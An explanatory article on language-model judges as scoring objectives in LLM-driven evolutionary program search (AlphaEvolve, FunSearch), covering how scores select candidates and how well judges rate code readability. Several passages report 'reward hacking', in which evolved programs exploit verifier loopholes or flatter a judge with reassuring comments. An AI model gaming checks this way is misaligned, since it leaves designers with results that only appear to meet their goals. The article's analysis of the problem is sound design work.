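# Language-model judges as objectives in automated search

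## Automated search and the place of a language-model judge

In automated search, a computer generates many attempts at something and keeps the best. Each attempt, called a *candidate*, may be a program, a prompt, a text or a scientific hypothesis. A scoring procedure ranks the candidates, the search builds new ones from those that scored well, and the cycle repeats, often for days. For most of the method's history, the score came from code or, occasionally, from a person. Designers can now also ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, how good a candidate is. A *judge* here is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or accept candidates.

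Language-model judges appeal to designers because much of what people want has no formula. A program's running time can be measured with a clock, but there is no similar way to measure how simple the program is or how novel a hypothesis is. However, a search keeps whatever raises the score, and the score can rise because the judge made a mistake as well as because the result is better.

### One turn of the loop

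Evolutionary program search varies programs, tests them, and generates new ones from those that score better. Two systems from Google DeepMind set the pattern for doing this with LLMs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolved a single function, typically ten to twenty lines long, using on the order of a million LLM samples. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described its successor, AlphaEvolve, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, uses only thousands of samples, and can optimise several scores at once. Similar open-source frameworks followed, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

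Suppose an engineer wants a fast, simple sorting routine, which is code that puts a list of numbers in order. To use AlphaEvolve, the engineer supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs, and special comments mark the parts that the system may rewrite. The evaluation function runs each candidate program on a few thousand lists, checks that every list comes back complete and in order, and times the work. AlphaEvolve calls this function on every candidate but cannot modify it, as Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of mathematicians using the system.

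Each iteration starts with the program database, which stores earlier candidates and their scores. The controller draws one program as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It favours good programs but does not draw only the very best, because a search that builds only on its current best program tends to get stuck. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, or islands, and periodically replaces the programs in the worse half of the islands with copies of good programs from the other half. AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with a method that preserves different kinds of program.

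Next the system assembles a prompt from the parent's code, the other programs, their scores, any background the engineer has provided, and an instruction to suggest an improvement. The LLM outputs an edit, usually a list of code segments, each paired with its replacement. For the sorting routine, it might propose a quicker method for very short lists. The controller applies the edit to the parent to produce a child program. The evaluator runs the child, and the system stores it in the database with its scores, so it can be used as a parent in later turns.

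Many such turns run in parallel. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Users look at charts, pictures and the top few candidates rather than reading every program. Between these checks, the score determines which lines of descent continue.

### Scores a computer can check

The evaluation function returns a dictionary of scalars, or named numbers, where higher is better by convention. For the sorting routine, the entries might be the share of lists it sorted correctly and the number it sorted per second. These scores influence which programs become parents. They also usually appear in the prompt next to the code, so the LLM has the earlier scores when it writes its next edit.

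In mathematics the evaluation function is often very short. When the search is for the largest graph with some property, the function runs the candidate program to obtain a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and described the evaluator as deterministic code.

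The best-known successes all have this character, since their results can be counted or measured. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with no three in a line, which was larger than any such set then known. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method, in use since 1969, needed 49. It also produced a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centres. More recently, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had improved a DNA-sequencing model, which then made 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.

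There are two reasons for the pattern. First, some problems are far easier to check than to solve, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose theirs for that property. Second, LLMs tend to produce plausible nonsense. If an exact test follows every proposal, a wrong idea wastes only the time it takes to run, and the search discards it before building on it. Novikov and colleagues credit programmatic evaluation with letting AlphaEvolve run for many steps. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, on the use of AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, also requires correctness that a computation can confirm or a human expert can certify. Google Cloud, which offers the system to customers, tells them to define their own "ground truth" evaluator.

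A coded evaluator can still have loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was a verifier that replaced a condition meant to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, with a discrete approximation. Bäuerle and colleagues, whose 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months, found that such failures were frequent. In one case the evolved program defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. One participant said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes", but a person who finds one can usually identify the line of code responsible and repair it, which isn't possible with a language-model judge.

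### Simplicity, and what the white paper offers

The engineer's evaluation function measures speed but not yet simplicity, and the obvious way to add simplicity is to compute an approximation of it. FunSearch does this in a small way by favouring shorter programs, as well as higher-scoring ones, when it samples programs to breed from. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to write models of how people and LLMs play a repeated game, ranks the programs by Halstead effort, a measure calculated from the operators and operands in the code. It then focuses on the simplest programs that fit the data well rather than the ones that fit best.

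Such formulas take little compute and give the same result every time, but they measure something narrower than what most programmers mean by "simple". For example, a sorting routine squeezed into one dense line is short, but it may be much harder to follow than a longer version with sensible names.

Novikov and colleagues discuss the problem briefly under "LLM-generated feedback", an optional feature of the evaluation step. They write that some desirable characteristics, such as the simplicity of the discovered program, are difficult to capture precisely in the user's evaluation function. Separate LLM calls can grade these properties, and the system can either add the grade to the dictionary of scores to help steer evolution or use it to discard solutions that fail a criterion. In the engineer's case, the dictionary might gain a third entry, a simplicity grade from 1 to 10, or the search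 might drop any routine that the judge marks as convoluted, however fast it runs. Great speed may make up for a poor grade in the first arrangement, depending on how the search combines its scores, but not in the second. Using separate calls keeps the grading apart from the proposing of edits, but Novikov and colleagues do not require a different model for the grading.

How well did this work? The white paper contains no measurement of it. Its ablations, experiments that take away one component at a time to see how much the system loses, cover five others:

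- the evolutionary process itself
- the problem-specific context in the prompts
- the evolution of the prompts' own instructions
- the ability to evolve a whole file
- the use of a mixture of models instead of a single small one

All five mattered in tests on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Both problems have exact scores, so they would have been a poor test of a judge. The paper does not compare runs with and without LLM grading or check the grades against human opinion, and it attributes none of its reported results to the feature. Its closing discussion states that LLM-provided evaluation "is not a setting we have optimized for", and cites Google's AI co-scientist, a system that develops and ranks hypotheses in ordinary language, as evidence that the approach is possible.

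Some of AlphaEvolve's output was still simple. Its data-centre scheduling rule is a single short formula, which the team preferred to a rival approach based on reinforcement learning partly because people could read and debug it. But the feedback during that search came from a simulator of the data centres, and the paper mentions no simplicity grade. For the matrix problem, the team wanted solutions made of near-whole numbers, so they asked for them in plain English in the prompt, while the evaluator rounded the entries and tested the result exactly. Researchers can evidently ask the LLM that writes the candidates for a property instead of scoring the property afterwards, though the paper does not measure how much the request helped.

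In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, lists LLM-generated feedback among AlphaEvolve's many adjustable settings. He writes that it is "anybody's guess" how much experience and experimentation it took to find settings that worked. The option's presence in the white paper is therefore weak evidence that it works. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a problem with one attempt to add LLM scores to OpenEvolve: repeated gradings of the same program spanned the entire scale.

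### When people supplied the scores

Evaluation by something other than a formula predates LLMs. In interactive evolution, a person replaces the evaluation function. Richard Dawkins popularised the idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that drew branching figures he called biomorphs. The user picked one, the program displayed slightly altered offspring, and the user picked again. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved images in much the same way. Viewers selected the ones they found interesting, so nobody had to define "interesting". But people are slow and get tired, so populations stayed small and runs short.

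A judge removes that bottleneck, since an engineer can have it grade ten thousand sorting routines overnight. But its grades only stand in for the preference of a person who may never look at most of the candidates. Dawkins picked biomorphs himself, and the goal of the search was to find ones he liked.

### Terms for the gap

The *designer's objective* is what the person who set up the search wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The engineer wants a routine that sorts correctly, runs fast, and that a colleague can understand on first reading. The search has no access to this objective, so it optimises a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for it. Here the proxy score would combine the measured speed with the judge's simplicity grade.

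Checking whether the engineer got what they wanted requires an *independent measure*, a measurement of the wanted property that the search never optimised. If the engineer wanted simple routines, a few programmers could rate the finished ones without knowing the judge's grades. If the engineer wanted fast routines, the finished ones could be timed on a fresh set of lists. Novikov and colleagues took this approach when they evolved a rule for dividing up large matrix computations on Google's chips. They optimised the rule on half of the real input sizes they had collected and used the other half to test whether it worked in general.

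*Gaming* means raising the proxy score through the judge's errors without improving the wanted property. If the judge tends to give better grades to code with reassuring comments, a routine that keeps its tangled logic but gains a comment calling the method straightforward will score higher, and its descendants will probably inherit the comment. The term doesn't imply intent, since variation and selection are enough to produce gaming. "Reward hacking", the term Bäuerle and colleagues use, is broader and also covers exploiting flaws in ordinary evaluation code.

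*Drift* is a growing gap between the proxy score and the designer's objective, caused by something that has changed since the search began. The candidates may have changed, so that late in a run the judge is grading routines quite unlike those the engineer first tested it on. The judge may have changed because its provider updated the model. Or the engineer may have read some of the results and realised that by "simple" they meant "easy to modify". Such changes of mind are normal in open-ended work. Bäuerle and colleagues argue that users typically cannot fully describe their objective before they start, and the mathematicians in their study worked out what to ask for by running experiments, looking at the results, and starting again with a modified version.

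Goodhart's law is commonly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, a judge's grade might track simplicity well across sorting routines that programmers wrote, but much less well across routines selected for high grades over thousands of rounds.

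## How a judge's verdict decides which candidates survive

A judge's grade affects a search only through the rule that uses scores to choose which candidates survive. Suppose the engineer's search has produced three correct sorting routines, each scored from 0 to 1 on measured speed and on simplicity as graded by the judge. Program A is the fastest but badly tangled. Program B is nearly as fast as A and much simpler. Program C is very easy to read but slow.

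| Program | Speed | Simplicity | Weighted sum, 0.1 on simplicity | Weighted sum, 0.8 on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.850 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.854 | 0.812 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.900 |

### Adding the grade to the speed

In a weighted sum, the engineer chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for simplicity and ranks programs by (1 − *w*) × speed + *w* × simplicity. B comes first at any weight between about 0.09 and 0.52. At a weight of 0.1, for example, B scores 0.854 and A scores 0.850. At a weight of 0.8, C comes first.

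If the judge misgrades a program by some amount, the program's total changes by that amount times *w*. At a weight of 0.1, overrating A by 0.05, about half a step on a ten-grade scale, lifts its total to 0.855, which is enough to beat B. At a weight of 0.3, the judge has three times the influence, but B's lead is harder to overturn. B is now ahead by 0.067, and the judge would have to underrate it by more than 0.22 for it to lose first place. A low weight therefore gives little protection against the judge's errors when the leading candidates are close together.

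How much a reversal matters depends on *selection pressure*, which is how strongly score differences affect which candidates survive and are built upon. A search that keeps only its top program would lose B, while one that picks parents at random but favours high scores would pick A and B about equally often with or without the reversal.

The metrics' scales also matter. If speed runs from 0 to 1 and the judge grades from 1 to 10, the grade dominates the combined score. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a page in the current AlphaEvolve developer guide, recommends dividing each metric by its value for the starting program, so that every metric begins at 1, and then adding the results. Google Cloud prefers sums to ratios because a ratio can change sharply when its denominator is small. For example, if the engineer divided speed by a complexity grade, lowering that grade from 2 to 1 would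 double a program's score.

### Keeping the scores apart

A Pareto comparison needs no weight. One program *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The search keeps the programs that no other program dominates, which are called the Pareto front. A, B and C all stay because each is simpler than the ones faster than it.

Misgrading can't remove A from the front, because no other program is as fast. C drops out only if the judge grades its simplicity at 0.80 or below, where B would dominate it. Overrating a program does more damage than underrating it. A routine with a speed of 0.10 and a true simplicity of 0.50 is worse than B on both, but it joins the front if the judge grades its simplicity at 0.96. It stays there until a program at least as fast gets a grade at least as high. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve's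 database also keeps the best program on each metric. The most overrated program could therefore hold a reserved place and serve as a parent.

Google Cloud advises users to limit themselves to three to five metrics, because dominance becomes rarer as metrics are added. If the metrics were unrelated, one of two programs would dominate the other in half of all pairs with two metrics, in one pair in 16 with five, and in one pair in 512 with ten. Almost every program would then be on the front, and the comparison would no longer select among them. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* adds that the search then spends most of its time on parents that do well on trivial or noisy metrics. An engineer who asks a judge for ten separate grades, covering naming, nesting, comments and so on, would have this problem, but could avoid it by averaging them into one grade.

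At the end of the search, someone still has to choose a program from the front. *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026) proposes using a language model to make this choice in a system that fits equations to microscope data. The usual rule there trades accuracy against the equation's length and ignores whether the equation makes physical sense. A judge used only at this point can choose badly, but its errors don't affect which candidates the search produces.

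### Gates, constraints and tie-breakers

A *gate* is a pass-or-fail check that removes a candidate regardless of its other scores. If the engineer requires a simplicity of at least 0.6 and then picks the fastest program left, A fails and B wins. The judge would have to overrate A by at least 0.20, or underrate B by more than 0.20, to change the result. Errors that don't move a score across the threshold have no effect, such as giving C 0.75 instead of 0.95.

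Near the threshold, the errors that matter most are wrongful passes. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of convoluted routines. If the search writes a thousand convoluted routines that are all faster than B, about fifty get through, and the fastest of those wins. Even without gaming, random errors can let a fast, tangled program through if the search tries often enough. Wrongful rejections are harder to notice, because nobody sees whether a discarded program might have led to better ones.

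Google Cloud recommends making correctness a hard gate and tells users to keep it out of the reward. A wrong program should get a failure score however fast it is. In the sorting example, a routine that returns every list unchanged would be extremely fast, and in a weighted sum its speed could make up for its failure to sort. Google Cloud calls this gate the primary defence against gaming.

Its advice on other constraints is less strict. A user can optimise one objective and subtract a penalty whenever another crosses a limit, then repeat the run with different limits to map the trade-off. In the example, minimum simplicities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would select A, B and C in turn. The penalty should also reflect how far a program misses the limit. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends this even for hard constraints, and suggests a score of 0.8 for a program that passes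 four of five tests, because a plain fail doesn't show the search how to improve. That advice is hard to reconcile with the hard gate, since a fast program with partial credit might outrank a slow, correct one. One way to follow both is to give failing programs partial credit but score them all below the worst correct program.

A judge has the least power when its verdict only breaks ties. Google Cloud's example is a game-playing program, scored by matches won plus *w* times the share of available points it scored. With *w* below 1, an extra win always counts for more than any number of points. A judge's simplicity grade could replace the share of points, and even the judge's worst mistake could not outweigh a win. When programs are scored by speed, a tie-breaker would hardly ever apply, because two programs almost never run at exactly the same speed.

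The usual answer is to treat nearly equal candidates as ties. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* did this with a computed measure of simplicity, choosing the simplest program whose fit to the data was within 0.005 of the best. With a margin of 0.05 on speed, the engineer would consider both A and B and choose B. However wrong the judge is, the engineer loses at most 0.05 in speed, provided the margin is measured from the fastest program found so far. If each program only had to come within 0.05 of its parent, small losses could add up over many generations.

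### Bins and written criticism

Some searches use MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into bins and keeps the best one in each, which stops one style of solution from taking over. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, with bins based on the length of the code and how much it differs from other programs. A new program enters an empty bin automatically but must score strictly higher than an existing program to replace it. A judge can assign candidates to bins instead, as in QDAIF, a method for evolving creative writing.

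When a judge's labels sort candidates into bins, a wrong label makes a candidate compete in the wrong bin. Suppose each bin keeps only its fastest routine, and the judge should label routine A convoluted and routine B simple. If it labels A simple and A is faster, A replaces B even though the judge labeled B correctly, and the search loses its only truly simple routine. The convoluted bin is left empty, so the next routine with that label gets in however slow it is.

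Judges can also write comments for the model that makes the next edit. The framework in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) passes on textual feedback as well as scores. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can do the same, and Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends specific, short comments. A mistaken comment changes later candidates, even though it doesn't remove any itself. If the judge wrongly complains that a helper function is confusing, the editing model may remove the function from one child after another.

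Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's comments help and harm edits in *OpenDeepThink*, a system that evolves solutions to programming-contest problems. The same Gemini model writes the programs and judges them in pairs. In one test, the model edited each of 500 programs once, 306 of which were wrong. Without feedback, it fixed 48 wrong programs and broke 4 correct ones. With only negative comments, it fixed 68 but broke 15. Comments from four pairwise comparisons, including favourable ones, did best, with 74 fixed and 6 broken. Hidden tests revealed the broken programs, but no such test exists for simplicity, and a judge that grades an edit prompted by its own bad comment may well reward it.

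### Absolute scores: ties and crowding

Of the inputs these rules can use, an absolute score takes the fewest judge calls, one per candidate, but judges tend to use only a small part of the scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. Picking the top-scored of four answers achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have made.

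The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The second figure is more relevant to evolutionary search, where all candidates attempt the same task. Landesberg studied a single choice, but ties would matter in repeated selection too. OpenEvolve, for instance, discards a new program that has the same score as the one in its bin, even if the new program is better by an amount too small to change the score.

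Scores also crowd together at the top. The judge in *Preserving What Matters* (2026) barely separated the summarisation models a team was choosing between, giving every model at least 9.97 out of 10 for avoiding made-up content on three public benchmarks. The amount of crowding varies between judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems, GPT-OSS judges spread their scores over the 1–10 scale while Qwen3 judges put most of theirs near 10. The language of the evaluation can also matter. The judges in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48 and gave the maximum about a third of the time in English and 14% of the time in Chinese. An engineer who switches judges would therefore need to recalibrate any gate or weight.

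### Comparisons and ratings

Asking a judge which of two candidates is better gets rid of most ties. On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg found that direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where the judge compared every pair and Landesberg counted the tokens used, comparison did worse than absolute scoring.

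Zhou and colleagues report a similar advantage for code. Given one correct and one incorrect program, their judge picked the correct one 86% of the time, compared with 59% for absolute verdicts. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the absolute method had to get both programs right, and most of its failures were ties in which it accepted both. By their numbers, breaking those ties at random would have raised the absolute method's score to about 79%.

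*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge as a gate in evolutionary search, accepting a child program only if the judge preferred it to its parent. The paper reports ten code-evolution experiments, on tasks such as packing circles into a square, with the final programs checked by exact scores. The pairwise gate beat absolute judging in eight experiments and tied in one. On circle packing with ShinkaEvolve, the pairwise gate reached 1.88 and absolute scoring 1.12. The absolute scores also decided which programs became parents, so the two methods differed in more than the format of the question. The best results on circle packing, up to 2.26, came from using the pairwise gate and choosing parents by exact score. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared a gate with a Pareto axis.

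If the search needs a full ranking, comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons for twenty candidates and about 50 million for ten thousand. Judges also tend to favour whichever candidate comes first or second in the prompt, so careful designs run each comparison twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of judge calls. Most systems therefore compare only some pairs and turn the results into ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength *s*, sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1 / (1 + exp(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)), and finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same idea but are updated after each comparison.

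Zhou and colleagues compare each of 20 candidates with four others per round, which takes 40 calls. Liu and colleagues tried an Elo version in which each child is compared with its parent and three other programs. In their prompt-evolution runs, it used about 2.4 times as many model calls as the ordinary search, compared with 1.7 times for the gate alone. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) place a new entry in a ranking by matching it with opponents of similar strength, as in a Swiss chess tournament. With ten thousand programs, each new one would need about 14 opponents.

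Ratings average out a judge's random mistakes. In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also discard verdicts that change when the order of the candidates is swapped, and track how uncertain each rating is. But they acknowledge that their method amplifies any consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for confidence over correctness. If a judge always favours heavily commented code, more comparisons reduce the uncertainty in the ratings without correcting that bias.

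A rating also assumes that a single ranking exists, but a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues found such cycles in 4% of cases when GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, compared the answers of three chatbots of clearly different quality, and in 8% when the chatbots were close in quality. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, the rate ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A low average can hide inconsistency on particular tasks. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found at least one cycle among the summaries of a third to a half of documents, depending on the judge.

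Xu and colleagues' results suggest that cycles are most likely among candidates that differ only slightly, as parents and children usually do. A search that replaces the parent whenever the judge prefers the child could go from A to C to B and back to A, counting every step as progress. Comparing candidates against a wider pool makes this less likely, but the resulting ratings may still mislead. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies, for example in choices between moral dilemmas, that random noise around one ranking could not explain.

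### Google's advice on using a judge at all

InfoQ reported in *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) that AlphaEvolve's customers run the evaluator on their own machines. They could therefore call a judge from it, much as the 2025 white paper proposed. Google Cloud now advises against using an LLM's rubric grades directly as the live score, because they are "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". The same candidate should always get the same score, because otherwise a program can survive by happening to get a generous grade.

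For subjective goals, Google Cloud suggests having an expert choose the better output in a series of pairs, fitting a logistic regression to those choices, and using the fitted formula as the score. A fixed formula can't produce cycles and takes almost no compute to run, but it reflects only the features someone has chosen to measure.

Readability is hard to capture in a metric. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve can shrink a file by up to half without hurting its performance if code length or complexity is a secondary metric. But when the metric is a raw character count, the LLM deletes all the comments. Google Cloud recommends structural measures instead, such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, or the number of nodes in its syntax tree. But renaming every variable to a single letter makes a program much harder to read without changing either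 measure.

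## How well judges measure simplicity and readability

A language-model judge would very likely notice single-letter variable names, which a count of branches or syntax-tree nodes would miss, and that is the main appeal of using one. It is harder to say whether its grades track simplicity more generally, partly because programmers use "simple" for several properties that can conflict.

### What "simple" can mean

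Both of these Python functions take the number of a month and return how many days it has, ignoring leap years. The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder, and `%` gives only the remainder.

```python
def days(m):
    return 28 + (m + m // 8) % 2 + 2 % m + 2 * (1 // m)
```

```python
def days_in_month(month):
    if month == 2:
        return 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
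    return 31
```

*Description length* is the amount of text, or the number of bits, needed to write a program down. Its theoretical form, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It is the same for any two programs that produce the same result, and no procedure can calculate it in general, so searches count the characters, tokens or syntax-tree nodes in each candidate program instead.

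*Cyclomatic complexity* is one plus the number of points where a program branches. *Halstead volume* is *N* log₂ *n*, where *N* is the total number of operators and operands in the code and *n* is the number of distinct ones. The *maintainability index*, which dates from the early 1990s, combines the Halstead volume *V*, the cyclomatic complexity *G* and the number of lines *L* as 171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*. A higher index is better. Tools use different versions of the formula.

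*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) defines a structural simplicity score that starts at 1 and loses up to 0.5 for branches, 0.3 for nesting and 0.2 for length. These penalties reach their maximums at a cyclomatic complexity of 20, eight levels of nesting and 200 lines, respectively.

The table gives these measures for the bodies of the two functions. Arithmetic signs, comparisons, `if` and `return` count as operators, and names and numbers count as operands.

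| Measure | `days` | `days_in_month` | Simpler by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, without indentation | 51 | 67 | `days` |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 3 | `days` |
| Halstead volume | 66 | 63 | `days_in_month`, narrowly |
| Maintainability index | 149 | 123 | `days` |
| Structural simplicity | 0.97 | 0.88 | `days` |

`days` scores better on four of the five measures, though few readers could follow it. Nearly all of its lead on the maintainability index comes from having one line instead of five.

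*Ease of reading* is how easily a person can take in the code, and researchers usually measure it by asking programmers for a rating. *Ease of explanation* is how little one person has to say for another to understand why the program is correct, and it has no standard formula. One sentence explains `days_in_month`: February has 28 days, four months have 30 and the rest have 31. `days` is harder to explain, because even after hearing what every operation does, a colleague would have to check twelve cases to believe it is correct.

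*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes readability, which depends on layout, indentation and naming, from understandability, which is how easily a reader can grasp the code's intent and logic. A program with a neat layout and good names can still be hard to understand if it relies on an obscure trick.

Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, give a real counterpart to `days`, a compact program that works out the day of the week and hides its month offsets in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest score, 1 out of 5. Four established models that calculate readability from features of the code placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles, but a judge based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified it as difficult. Wang and Barr also criticise cyclomatic complexity, which rises so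 closely with the number of lines that a line count often predicts difficulty at least as well.

Structural measures also ignore names. Archibald and Thijssen compare two C functions that find the largest number in a list with the same loop and the same test. The variables are named `max` and `arr` in one function and `iVar2` and `param_1` in the other, as they might be in the output of a decompiler (a tool that turns machine code back into source code). To distinguish such pairs, they add surprisal, which measures how improbable each token is under a small language model, given the code before it. Surprisal is calculated from the model's token probabilities, without prompting the model to judge the code.

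### Repeatable scores and correct ones

A judge is *reliable* if it always gives the same program the same score, and *valid* if its score tracks the property the designer cares about. A judge that gave every program 7 out of 10 would be perfectly reliable but useless, because its scores wouldn't distinguish better programs from worse ones.

In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) tested reliability by asking nine models to score the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. They made four versions of each class and repeated every request ten times. In 385 of the 432 combinations of model, class and version, all ten scores were identical. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores never varied, while Gemini 2.0 Pro accounted for 18 of the 47 combinations with varying scores. Other judges are far less steady. For example, repeated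 gradings by the judge in the bijection study spanned the entire scale. A judge that uses only a few round numbers can more easily give the same score each time, but it will also produce more ties.

Checking whether a judge measures readability means comparing its scores with human ratings, but people disagree about what is readable. According to *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), individual raters' scores in earlier studies had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the mean rating. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) used GPT-4o to predict the labels that particular developers would give. GPT-4o did worse than an older classifier that uses measured features of the code. When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that up to a third of the human evaluations were self-contradictory. Averaging over many raters removes much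 of this noise, but an engineer who wants code that one particular team finds readable can't rely on the average.

### Judges compared with human readers

The largest comparison is CoReEval, a benchmark that Ouédraogo and colleagues built from 656 snippets of Java, Python and CUDA (a language for programming graphics chips). Programmers and computer science students had already rated each snippet from 1 to 5. Ten models scored the snippets under many prompts and settings, in more than 1.4 million evaluations. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and six small open models, all of which are now old.

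The judges rated 65% of the snippets as readable, compared with 44% for people, and the gap was widest in CUDA, at 49% against 16%. They also ranked the snippets poorly, which does more harm in a search than generous scoring, because raising every score equally doesn't change the order of the candidates. The rank correlation between judges and people, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.25 in Java and approximately zero in Python and CUDA. For scores that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that judges put about 58% of random pairs in the same order as people do, compared with 50% by chance.

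The judges' reasons may help explain this. Comments, naming, indentation and structure made up 82% of the points they mentioned, while complexity made up 10% and clarity 8%, although the prompt had listed all six as criteria.

Ouédraogo and colleagues then rewrote the prompts around six criteria that developers had endorsed in earlier research, such as nesting and a clear purpose. The explanations changed substantially, with the share that mentioned nesting rising from 12% to 85% for ordinary Java code. However, the average error across all snippets barely changed, from 0.98 to 1.00 on the five-point scale, and the models disagreed with one another more than before. The new criteria reduced the error only on Java test code, from 0.88 to 0.83. An engineer who checks a judge's grades by reading its explanations could easily be misled, because the explanations can improve a great deal without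 the grades becoming more accurate.

Newer judges do better. Wang and Barr gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the best simple prompt from CoReEval and tested it on 1,100 samples from six human-rated collections. Its rank correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.54, which means it ordered about 69% of random pairs the way people did. The correlation was 0.52 on the collection that supplied CoReEval's Python and CUDA snippets. But that figure also covers Java, and a judge can get part of the correlation just by rating CUDA below the other languages.

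The figures behind that average range from 0.21 to 0.76. The highest comes from only 17 programs with two ratings each. The lowest comes from 100 three-statement snippets with 121 ratings each, so the human ratings in that comparison are unusually reliable. A formula by Posnett and colleagues, which uses only line count, Halstead volume and entropy (a measure of how varied the tokens are), averaged 0.53 across the same six collections, within 0.01 of one of the best judges available. Wang and Barr's own model, a linear formula with 11 features, reached 0.63. They chose its features using all six collections, an advantage the three-feature formula did not have, and this may have inflated its score.

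The same judge was much better at recognising deliberate damage. Wang and Barr took 200 production classes and applied 13 changes that should make code harder to read, one at a time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the damaged version lower than the original in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. It almost never missed garbled names or a compacted layout. It was weakest on changes to expressions, such as writing ordinary numbers in hexadecimal, where it responded correctly in 75% of Java cases. An evolutionary search also compares versions of one program, so these results are more relevant to it than correlations across unrelated snippets. But each test made the code worse in only one way, whereas a real edit may improve the names while complicating the logic, so the judge has to weigh the two.

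The ratings of one of the three-statement snippets suggest that judges have trouble weighing the flaws they find. People gave the snippet 2.6 out of 5, near the bottom of its collection. GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out a one-letter name, unexplained true-or-false arguments and a long final line, but still gave it 18 out of 20.

Whether such a judge does as well as a single human rater is disputed. A correlation of 0.54 looks about as good as the 0.5 that individuals achieve, but *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that three frontier models fell significantly below a matched human baseline on code readability. A matched baseline measures people against pooled labels too, which are less noisy than one person's labels and therefore easier to agree with. In another of the paper's tasks, judges' agreement with the pooled label was 0.50 to 0.56, which is higher than the 0.40 that people achieved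 with each other but lower than the matched human figure of 0.57.

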